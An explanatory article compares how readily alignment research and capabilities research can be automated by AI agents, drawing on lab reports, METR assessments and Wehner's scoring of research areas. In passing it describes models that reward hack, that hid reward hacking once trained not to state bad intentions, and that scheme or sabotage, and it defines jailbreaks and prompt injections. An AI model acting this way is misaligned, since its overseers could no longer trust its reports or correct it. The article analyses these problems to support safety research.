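# How far alignment research can be automated, compared with capabilities research

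## What does it mean to automate a field of research?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits that their developers intend, and how to tell whether they do. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. Until recently, people did nearly all the work in both fields. AI agents now do some of it. These are language models that use tools to work through many steps, such as writing code and then running it. The AI news outlet Transformer reports in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim their models have already contributed to their own development. It is an open question whether agents can take over as much of alignment research as of capabilities research.

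Alignment research is a much smaller field than capabilities research. According to Transformer, roughly 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 were by 2025. Most AI research resources still go into making systems faster, smarter and cheaper.

Alignment in this sense is about what a system tries to do. If a model tries to do what its developers intend but is too weak to succeed, that is a failure of capability. "Safety research" is a broader term that also includes work on testing models and making them hard to abuse.

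### The agendas

Alignment and safety researchers divide their work into agendas, each with its own problem, methods and standards of success. Safety training changes a model's behaviour by training it further, for instance so that it flatters users less. Robustness research tries to make good behaviour hold up when someone is working against it, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play (a jailbreak) or hiding an instruction in a web page for any agent that reads it (a prompt injection).

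Other agendas aim to find out what a model is like. Evaluations test what it can do and what it tends to do. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside it. Model organisms, a term borrowed from biology, are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study the flaw and check whether their detection methods find it.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways in which people, or weaker models, can supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes the tasks involved as ones where expertise, cost or time limits what a human evaluator can do. AI control is the design of monitoring and restrictions that should prevent serious harm even if a model is working against its developers. Alignment theory uses argument and mathematics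 to study questions such as what it means for a system to be an agent.

### Where the aim came from

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed that people build a "minimum viable product" for alignment instead of trying to solve the whole problem themselves. This would be an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. A year later this became the official goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team wrote that its goal was "to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer recounts. Leike explained on the podcast AXRP, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the idea was to offload as many alignment research tasks as possible to an automated system. He told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic because evaluating work is easier than producing it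 for many tasks, including alignment research. If that is right, people can direct a great deal of research that they could never have carried out themselves.

Automating alignment research is circular, because somebody has to align the automated researcher before it can safely help. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay that responds to the AXRP interview, answers that existing techniques could align a weak researcher, which could help to align a somewhat stronger one, and so on. According to the essay, this depends on the researcher being easier to align than a superintelligence, since otherwise the plan replaces one hard problem with another just as hard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks this condition holds. He argues that people who could align a superintelligence could also align something less powerful, so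 aligning the researcher is no harder, and he suspects that it is much easier.

In 2023, automating alignment research was mostly a plan. OpenAI had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it of little use, according to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*. The Superalignment team has since broken up, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, where "automated alignment researcher" (AAR) now means something more modest. The AARs built for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) are agents that propose, run and revise experiments on a problem that people have set them.

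### Help with some stages, or all of them

The stages of a research project include choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. Researchers then have to combine those results with many others to reach a broader judgement. In alignment, the broadest is what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

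Agents have made the most progress in the middle of that sequence. According to Transformer, current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe how the division of labour might change. At first, agents would optimise against measures chosen by people, generate test environments and monitor the outputs of other models, while people set the direction and put together the safety assessment. Later, agents would invent the measures, propose new lines of research and increasingly write the assessments too, while people reviewed their work much as a funding body reads reports from its grant-holders.

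"AI is automating alignment research" can describe either situation, though the two are very different. Even in the early one, the stages of research are not cleanly separated. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Besides executing the attacks, the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Each of these choices affects how useful the experiment is as evidence.

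Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe or good. A laboratory could have an alignment MVP without handing off, for instance by letting agents work without pause while people read the output and step in when something looks wrong. *Automation collapse* argues that if validating the agents' research depends on empirical tests, people will still have to do the safety assurance, and that this work will be much like what human-written methods require.

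### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

Whether an agent can take over a task depends a good deal on whether people can tell if it has done the task well. Clear verdicts can be used to train the agent, and even without training, they let people try things and keep what works. Bowkis and colleagues adopt Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

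Fuzzy tasks can still be automated. It is hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily and can correct a machine that doesn't. Automation is harder when human judgement is itself systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Most of the field accepted it without good evidence, so a reviewer from the field would have approved papers that assumed it. Physicists were able to correct the mistake because later experiments exposed it.

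A related term, "outcome-gradable", describes problems more than tasks and means that a score computed from the result shows whether an attempt succeeded. Much of capabilities research has this form, since researchers can train a model, run it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can often do something similar. Chen and colleagues note that public benchmarks already exist for many known failures, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks. They contrast these failures with problems like scalable oversight, where no such benchmark shows whether an attempt succeeded.

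But a benchmark score for deception is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for whether a capable model will deceive people in earnest when it has the opportunity, and nobody can safely give it that opportunity to find out. Capabilities researchers rely on proxies too, but if a coding benchmark is a poor proxy for useful programming, users will notice soon enough and the developers can try again. In alignment, the problem of lowering the score may be entirely outcome-gradable while the question of what the lower score means stays fuzzy.

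### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. His scheme, which he calls highly simplified, has become a handy way to compare alignment research with capabilities research.

In the easiest domains, researchers can judge a result by whether a number improved. His standard example from capabilities research is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Alignment research has numbers like this too, such as how often a model flatters its users or how often it reward hacks, meaning that it raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

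Carlsmith uses "normal science" to mean work that people judge by asking whether the experiment was well designed, whether the hypothesis fits the data and what to test next. These questions are fuzzier, but experiments keep correcting the answers, as do proofs in mathematical work. Much alignment research is of this sort. One of his examples is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. A falling count of bad intentions would have looked like success, and the researchers had to check the model's behaviour to see that it wasn't. Capabilities research includes similar work, such as finding out why a change to the training data helps a small model but not a large one. Carlsmith notes that he is not a capabilities researcher and is going by impression here.

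That leaves conceptual research, where people have to judge the work before any experiment or proof can settle it, and rely mainly on thinking and arguing. His model cases are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes the early proposals for scalable oversight, work on threats that nobody can test for yet, and building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He lists no capabilities research under this heading. He does mention an overall plan for building artificial general intelligence, as a task on which a flattering model might simply echo the asker's views. Such a plan would seem to belong here, since it could be tested only by following it for years.

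The category depends on how people can check a piece of work, not on how deep the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science. Research can also change category. Deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training for ulterior reasons, began as pure argument and became partly testable once models grew capable enough.

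Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual alignment research, because people have often failed to agree about it, so he would automate empirical alignment research first. He is not sure that conceptual research will be hard to automate, since current models already seem to him decent at philosophy and conceptual work does not have to wait for experiments.

### How much partial automation is worth

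Suppose that agents can do some of the work in a field and not the rest. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain. Let a project take one unit of time, and let agents do a share *f* of the work *s* times faster than people. The remainder still takes 1 − *f*, and the accelerated part takes *f*/*s*, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

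If agents work ten times as fast as people and can do 80% of the work, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, and the project goes about 3.6 times faster. If they can do only half the work, the denominator is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and the project goes about 1.8 times faster. As the agents' speed increases without limit, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speedups approach 5 and 2. They can't go higher because the work left to people still takes as long as before.

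These ceilings are low compared with Leike's original ambition of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calculates that even a thousand years of work in a week is a 52,000-fold speed-up, which would require agents to do about 99.998% of the work. In its more realistic scenario, an agent writes a paper that would have taken a person 100 hours, and a person spends one hour reading and evaluating it, which caps the speed-up at a hundredfold.

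The formula also somewhat overstates the gains from automation, because it assumes that agents create no new work. If people spend an extra tenth of the project's original time checking the agents' output, the overall speedup in the example falls from 3.6 to about 2.6. But better agents may raise *f* as well as *s*, and the large gains come from raising *f*.

The comparison between the fields matters because both draw on the same agents. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the building of more capable ones, and in the other, they speed up the work of making such systems safe. He most fears a situation where the first loop runs fast while the second still depends on slow and scarce human researchers. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* gives an example in which artificial general intelligence and a solution to alignment are each ten years of human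 work away, so without automation they would arrive together. As an invented illustration, suppose agents can do 80% of capabilities research and 50% of alignment research, and work ten times as fast as people in both. Artificial general intelligence would then take about 2.8 years and a solution to alignment about 5.5.

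## Why does capabilities research suit AI agents?

The 80% and 50% in that example are illustrative, but there are reasons to expect agents to take over a larger share of capabilities research than of alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas on how well they suit automation and makes the same forecast. The essay's author says the quality of feedback persuaded him most.

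### Working towards a score

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude looks for wasted time, rewrites part of the code, runs it, times it and repeats. It might find that the processor sits idle while the next batch of data loads, and change the code so that loading and computing overlap. Each new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original, because otherwise the easiest way to save time would be to train the model less.

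The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so a score of 10 means a ten-minute run now takes one minute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a score of 4.

Anthropic took these measurements on its own models, and it warns against expecting a 52-fold speedup in real training. The number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and code that engineers have tuned for years can presumably be improved less. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative, because they all did the same task.

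The task suits an agent because people decided beforehand what the goal was and how to measure success. They don't have to debate whether a faster program that passes the checks is an improvement, and developers can also use the score to train the next agent.

### Prediction loss as a cheap stand-in

It is harder to find out whether a new training method makes a model more intelligent. Training a full-sized model each time would cost far too much, so researchers train small ones and compare how well they predict text that they have not seen. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the prediction loss is

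$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the ones before it. Better predictions mean a lower loss. An agent can change the training method, train a small model, read off *L* and try again, much as it does with running time.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this loss has long been the company's main measure of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Tested on OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from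 about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the newest of the three.

Loss is still a proxy, and Pachocki acknowledges its weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. For example, letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it much more capable but leaves its loss unchanged.

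That omission can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. An agent working only to lower the loss would have contributed little to that progress. Zvi also mentions a concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

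### Code, papers and many attempts at once

Experiments in capabilities research are programs, so an agent with access to the computers can run them from start to finish, whereas a chemistry agent needs a person or robot to handle the flasks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would have expected a person to take two or three days. Much experimental alignment work also consists of programs, so it shares this advantage.

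AI agents have more material to learn from in capabilities research than in alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that agents should do better in areas with many published papers and open codebases, because developers can train them on that material, and that safety research has less of it. Carlsmith likewise lists scarce data among the ways automated alignment research could fail, since alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback.

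Published code also gives agents something to practise on. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. A researcher who can't reproduce existing results will struggle to find new ones, though finding new ones takes much more than that skill.

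Agents can also make many attempts at once. If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

Making many attempts is only useful if somebody can quickly identify the successful ones. When the goal is a faster training program, a timer and a set of checks are enough. If an expert has to spend a day evaluating each attempt, a hundred attempts take a hundred days of expert work.

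Making many attempts does not help every part of capabilities research. Ben West, commenting on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, suspects that having many mediocre ideas for improving pretraining is of little use. But mediocre examples of an AI attacker slipping a back door into code are quite useful for AI control research, even if they would fool only amateurs, so in this respect some safety work suits agents better than some capabilities work.

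Companies also have a commercial reason to automate capabilities research. A method that trains the same model with less computing power saves the developer money immediately, and a better coding model brings in customers. The essay predicts that companies will put more staff, compute and funding into automating capabilities research. Carlsmith finds some comfort in the commercial motive. The difficulty of judging an agent's work holds back automation in many profitable fields, so companies have a strong reason to solve it, and alignment researchers could then use the solutions. He worries that the solutions will arrive too late, after automated capabilities research has used up the time available.

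### What the laboratories report

Most figures on how much AI research is now done by agents come from the companies that sell those agents. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

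In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where AI does it with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

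Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The 26% also can't be put into Amdahl's formula as the share *f* that agents do, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, and Claude also speeds up a good deal of work that it doesn't lead.

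Anthropic reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion. This may mean that its safety researchers handed work to agents at least as readily as their colleagues did. The difference could also arise because people direct the biggest training runs, which would add to total compute but not to the AI-driven portion. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research needs a lot of thought and little compute.

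OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Does faster work mean faster progress?

Writing code four times as fast does not necessarily speed up a researcher's discoveries by the same factor. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

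There are good reasons to distrust such answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has timed open-source developers working with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a later round, which METR (2026) reported in February, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefit most. It also found developers' own estimates of their speedup quite unreliable. When Anthropic cited an earlier staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how they were framed.

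Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines how much faster staff would speed up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or about a 40-fold gain. The post argues that this estimate is far too high. Its author guesses that progress would double if people did their work about five times as fast, and interprets another forecasting model as implying about eight times as fast.

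For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, the outside organization METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing Anthropic staff. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

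It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of about twice. Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant. By then, staff claimed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Still, a doubling of progress alongside a claimed twelvefold productivity gain fits Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's.

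METR's estimate has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in other tasks, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

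### Choosing the question and judging the answer

In all these accounts, people still decide what to work on. Anthropic says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

It tried to measure one small part of that judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

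In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment. According to Anthropic, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents never had to decide what was worth studying or what would count as success.

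Opinions differ on how much this dependence on people holds capabilities research back. Anthropic argues that ideas as significant as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If most progress comes from this kind of work, agents with mediocre judgement can still speed it up a great deal, as long as people steer them.

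### Waiting for compute

An agent can write the code for a large training run in an afternoon, but the run may still take weeks. A laboratory with enough chips for one such run cannot try a hundred ideas at that size, however many agents propose them.

Small experiments only partly get around this. A change that lowers a small model's loss may not help a large one, and the surest way to find out is to train the large one. Anthropic had a similar problem in the project on supervising stronger models, where the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

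This is why *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* treats pretraining as the exception among the areas of capabilities research. The scores there are excellent, but extra labour helps less when compute is the main constraint. According to the essay, though, better-designed experiments could get more out of the same chips.

Pachocki expects more from agents in pretraining than the essay does. He points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He doubts that alignment and monitoring will progress fast enough for developers to make full use of those advances safely. His evidence is mainly an analogy with the sudden success of OpenAI's models in mathematics, though, unlike in pretraining research, a model can work on a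 proof without first training another model. The loss of OpenAI's models did fall steeply in 2026, but OpenAI attributes that mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

METR saw no sign that compute or any other bottleneck would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion, and that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

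### Measuring abler models

As models improve, measuring their abilities takes longer. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. It hired programmers and timed them to establish these lengths, Understanding AI explains. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. By spring 2026, METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

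A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that the time needed to test models will slow capabilities research in particular. Suppose that a model does well on most tasks that take a week. The obvious way to test whether a new training method has improved it is to give it harder tasks, but each trial then takes a very long time. Researchers have to put a lot of effort into making the tests faster, or find a faster proxy for the ability they care about.

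The commenter exempts efficiency work and pretraining from this problem. Efficiency work keeps the model's ability fixed, so researchers need only measure cost, and they can already measure pretraining progress by prediction loss. The problem remains for other work, such as improving a model after pretraining or building better tools around it. Another commenter thinks pretraining alone might enable models to do tasks of one to three months, but expects pretraining data to start running out in the early 2030s.

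On this argument, alignment researchers are less affected as models become able to do longer tasks. Their natural test would be to give an AI system enough power to take over and see whether it does, but that would take far too long and was never an option anyway. Many of the proxies they use instead involve short tasks. A test of honesty, for example, can stay short even when the model can work for a week, though it remains a proxy.

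## Which alignment agendas lack labour and which lack insight?

An alignment agenda is labour-limited if it is mainly held back by a shortage of working hours, and insight-limited if it is mainly held back by a shortage of good new ideas. AI agents give a research field something like a large number of extra engineers, who work quickly and competently but seldom have an important new idea. They would help labour-limited agendas a great deal. They would add little to insight-limited ones until someone had a better idea, because people there already have time to try every good idea they can think of.

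One way to tell whether an agenda lacks labour or insight is to imagine giving it another hundred competent engineers. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities could put them to work at once, because it has too few people to build the test environments it needs. A theorist trying to understand what it means for a system to have a goal would struggle to find work for them.

Extra engineers also help more when the work divides into independent parts. A hundred engineers can run a hundred separate one-day experiments in a day, but if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, they need a hundred days, the same as one engineer. Extra engineers also help more when mediocre attempts are useful, as they are in AI control but probably not in theories of agency.

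An agenda can be short of ideas and still gain a lot from labour. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives an example from parameter decomposition, an interpretability method that tries to split a network's weights into simpler components. Its author believes that research on existential risk from AI mostly lacks good ideas, but the team spent most of its time testing the ideas it already had. It trained small models with many combinations of settings, used the charts to guess what was going wrong, adjusted the training and tried again. With more than twenty variations to test, nobody could try every combination. Agents could run a few rounds of this by themselves and show people selected results. The author guessed that better tools, even without better models, would make the work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

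Two months later the author cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs went from under an hour to more than three, and the results were harder to read. This made it worth thinking carefully about which variation to try. Labour had become much less useful to the same agenda, so a ranking of whole agendas can go out of date within months. Both estimates are one researcher's guesses. A commenter agreed that researchers waste a ridiculous amount of time on trivial tasks, but doubted that these are easy to hand to an agent.

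### Automating a procedure and automating research

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) is an early account of which safety work agents could take over first. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, distinguishes pipeline automation, in which agents carry out a procedure that people have designed, from research automation, in which they increasingly come up with the ideas as well. He thought that agents could already run many safety pipelines but was much more sceptical that they could do research.

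Hobbhahn's clearest example of a pipeline is evaluations. Language models have been writing large sets of simple test questions since 2022. He expects agents to move on to building complex environments, and then to maintain perhaps a million of them around the clock while people decide which threats to test for. Agents would choose the threats too only at the last stage. He thinks building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research in general, so specialised agents might master it at least a model generation earlier. He expects red teaming to develop in much the same way.

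Hobbhahn is also optimistic about monitoring, where one model watches another's actions for signs of harm. Researchers could make a lot of progress with almost no new insight by rewording the monitor's instructions, changing its training data or combining several monitors. They could also train the monitor against a model that keeps trying to get past it. He guesses that a well-designed setup of this kind would keep producing better monitors even after researchers had spent more than a million dollars on it.

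Some interpretability work mostly needs labour, and some also needs insight. An agent can try a different mathematical function in an existing method, since this takes little besides execution. Inventing a new approach also takes theoretical insight, and Hobbhahn expects it to be much harder to automate than the typical capabilities project. He points out that after about five years of trying, researchers still don't have a clear way to judge new approaches.

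He classes scalable oversight, model organisms and the science of deep learning (the study of how and why neural networks learn) as limited by insight. He thinks scalable oversight was too young a field for better execution to help much, and that the other two exist mainly to produce insights.

Some of this now looks too pessimistic about agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents far outperformed two human researchers on a scalable oversight problem involving weak supervisors. That problem evidently lacked labour, at least once people had found a way to score it. Similarly, in safety training, the best methods devised by Chen and colleagues' agents beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and revise it. Guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the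 agents' results. Neither result is much evidence about problems that nobody has yet found a way to score.

### Ten areas and seven factors

Jan Wehner's essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) tries to quantify these differences. Wehner, a governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks in what order AI will speed up ten research areas to ten times today's pace. An area can reach that speed without full automation, for example if agents do the slow parts and people do the rest.

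Wehner gives each area a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for whatever makes a speedup more likely. The overall score is a weighted average,

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *s* is the score on a factor and *w* is its weight. Feedback quality has a weight of 2.5, and so does the question of whether a lack of compute holds the area back. The balance between engineering and insight has a weight of 1.5, and task length 1.0. Commercial incentive (0.5), the risk of sabotage by scheming models (0.4) and the amount of available training data (0.2) count for much less.

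The scores are subjective. Wehner chose his own after skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. He then averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight. He spent about a week thinking about the question and describes himself as quite uncertain about both the scores and the weights. The table shows the three factors with the largest weights, with scores rounded to one decimal place.

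| Area | Engineering rather than insight | Clear feedback | Not held back by compute | Overall, all seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 7.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
| AI control | 6.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 4.6 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Scalable oversight | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 1.5 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |
| **Safety average** | 4.9 | 3.4 | 8.1 | **5.21** |
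| Agent scaffolding (the tools around a model) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Training and running efficiency | 6.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | 8.9 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Post-training | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Pretraining methods | 6.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| **Capabilities average** | 7.1 | 7.5 | 4.5 | **6.45** |

The engineering column most closely tracks the distinction between labour and insight. Dangerous-capability evaluations and AI control fall on the labour side, alignment theory falls far to the insight side, and scalable oversight and interpretability fall in between. Hobbhahn's account is broadly similar. Alignment theory also lowers the safety average considerably. The other four safety areas average 5.50, and three of them score higher than pretraining.

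The 1.2-point gap Wehner finds between safety and capabilities depends heavily on the two factors with the most weight, feedback quality and compute. Without feedback quality, his scores average 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities, so the gap nearly vanishes. Without compute, the averages are 4.03 and 7.27, and the gap widens to 3.2 points. Scheming matters much less, since the averages without it are 5.40 and 6.34.

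On these scores, capabilities research is ahead of alignment research because its results are easier to check, and it is mainly a shortage of chips that keeps it from getting much further ahead. METR tentatively expects that a lack of compute will not soon halt progress at Anthropic. If that is right, the shortage may not hold capabilities research back for long.

Adding up the factors lets a high score on one make up for low scores on the others. Alignment theory gets nearly three quarters of its overall score from its 10 for not being short of compute, but needing no chips does not help theorists much if they lack ideas and cannot tell good ones from bad. It may be more realistic to assume that an area moves only as fast as its worst factor allows. Of the three factors in the table, feedback scores lowest in every safety area and compute scores lowest in every capabilities area. Ranking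 areas by their lowest score would move dangerous-capability evaluations from first to fourth among the safety areas and put pretraining below every safety area except theory. This order is only rough, because a 4 for feedback may not slow an area as much as a 4 for compute. But it suggests that safety researchers most need better ways to tell whether an attempt has worked, and that more hours or ideas will not get them very far without this.

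Wehner lists other factors the model omits, including how well the work divides into parallel parts and where it has to wait for people. A commenter also objected that the five capabilities areas all belong to the current way of building language models. The invention of the Transformer would not have fitted into any of them. If the next big advance in capabilities needs an idea of that kind, capabilities research is more limited by insight than the table suggests. Wehner accepted this and said his forecast would be much less relevant if artificial general intelligence came by another route.

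### A ranking with evaluations in sixth place

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks the fields differently. It puts scalable oversight first and interpretability second, followed by AI control, model organisms and emergent misalignment (in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly). Evaluations are only sixth. The rest of the list is technical governance, building new organisations and two kinds of theory. The author, who is just moving into the field, calls the ranking rough and hand-wavy.

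It rates each field out of five on two things, the quality of feedback and the incentive for companies to automate the work. Wehner also counts five other factors, but they don't explain the disagreement. Averaging only his scores for feedback and incentive still leaves dangerous-capability evaluations tied with AI control for first place among his safety areas. The disagreement must therefore come from the ratings themselves, which differ largely because the two authors have different things in mind.

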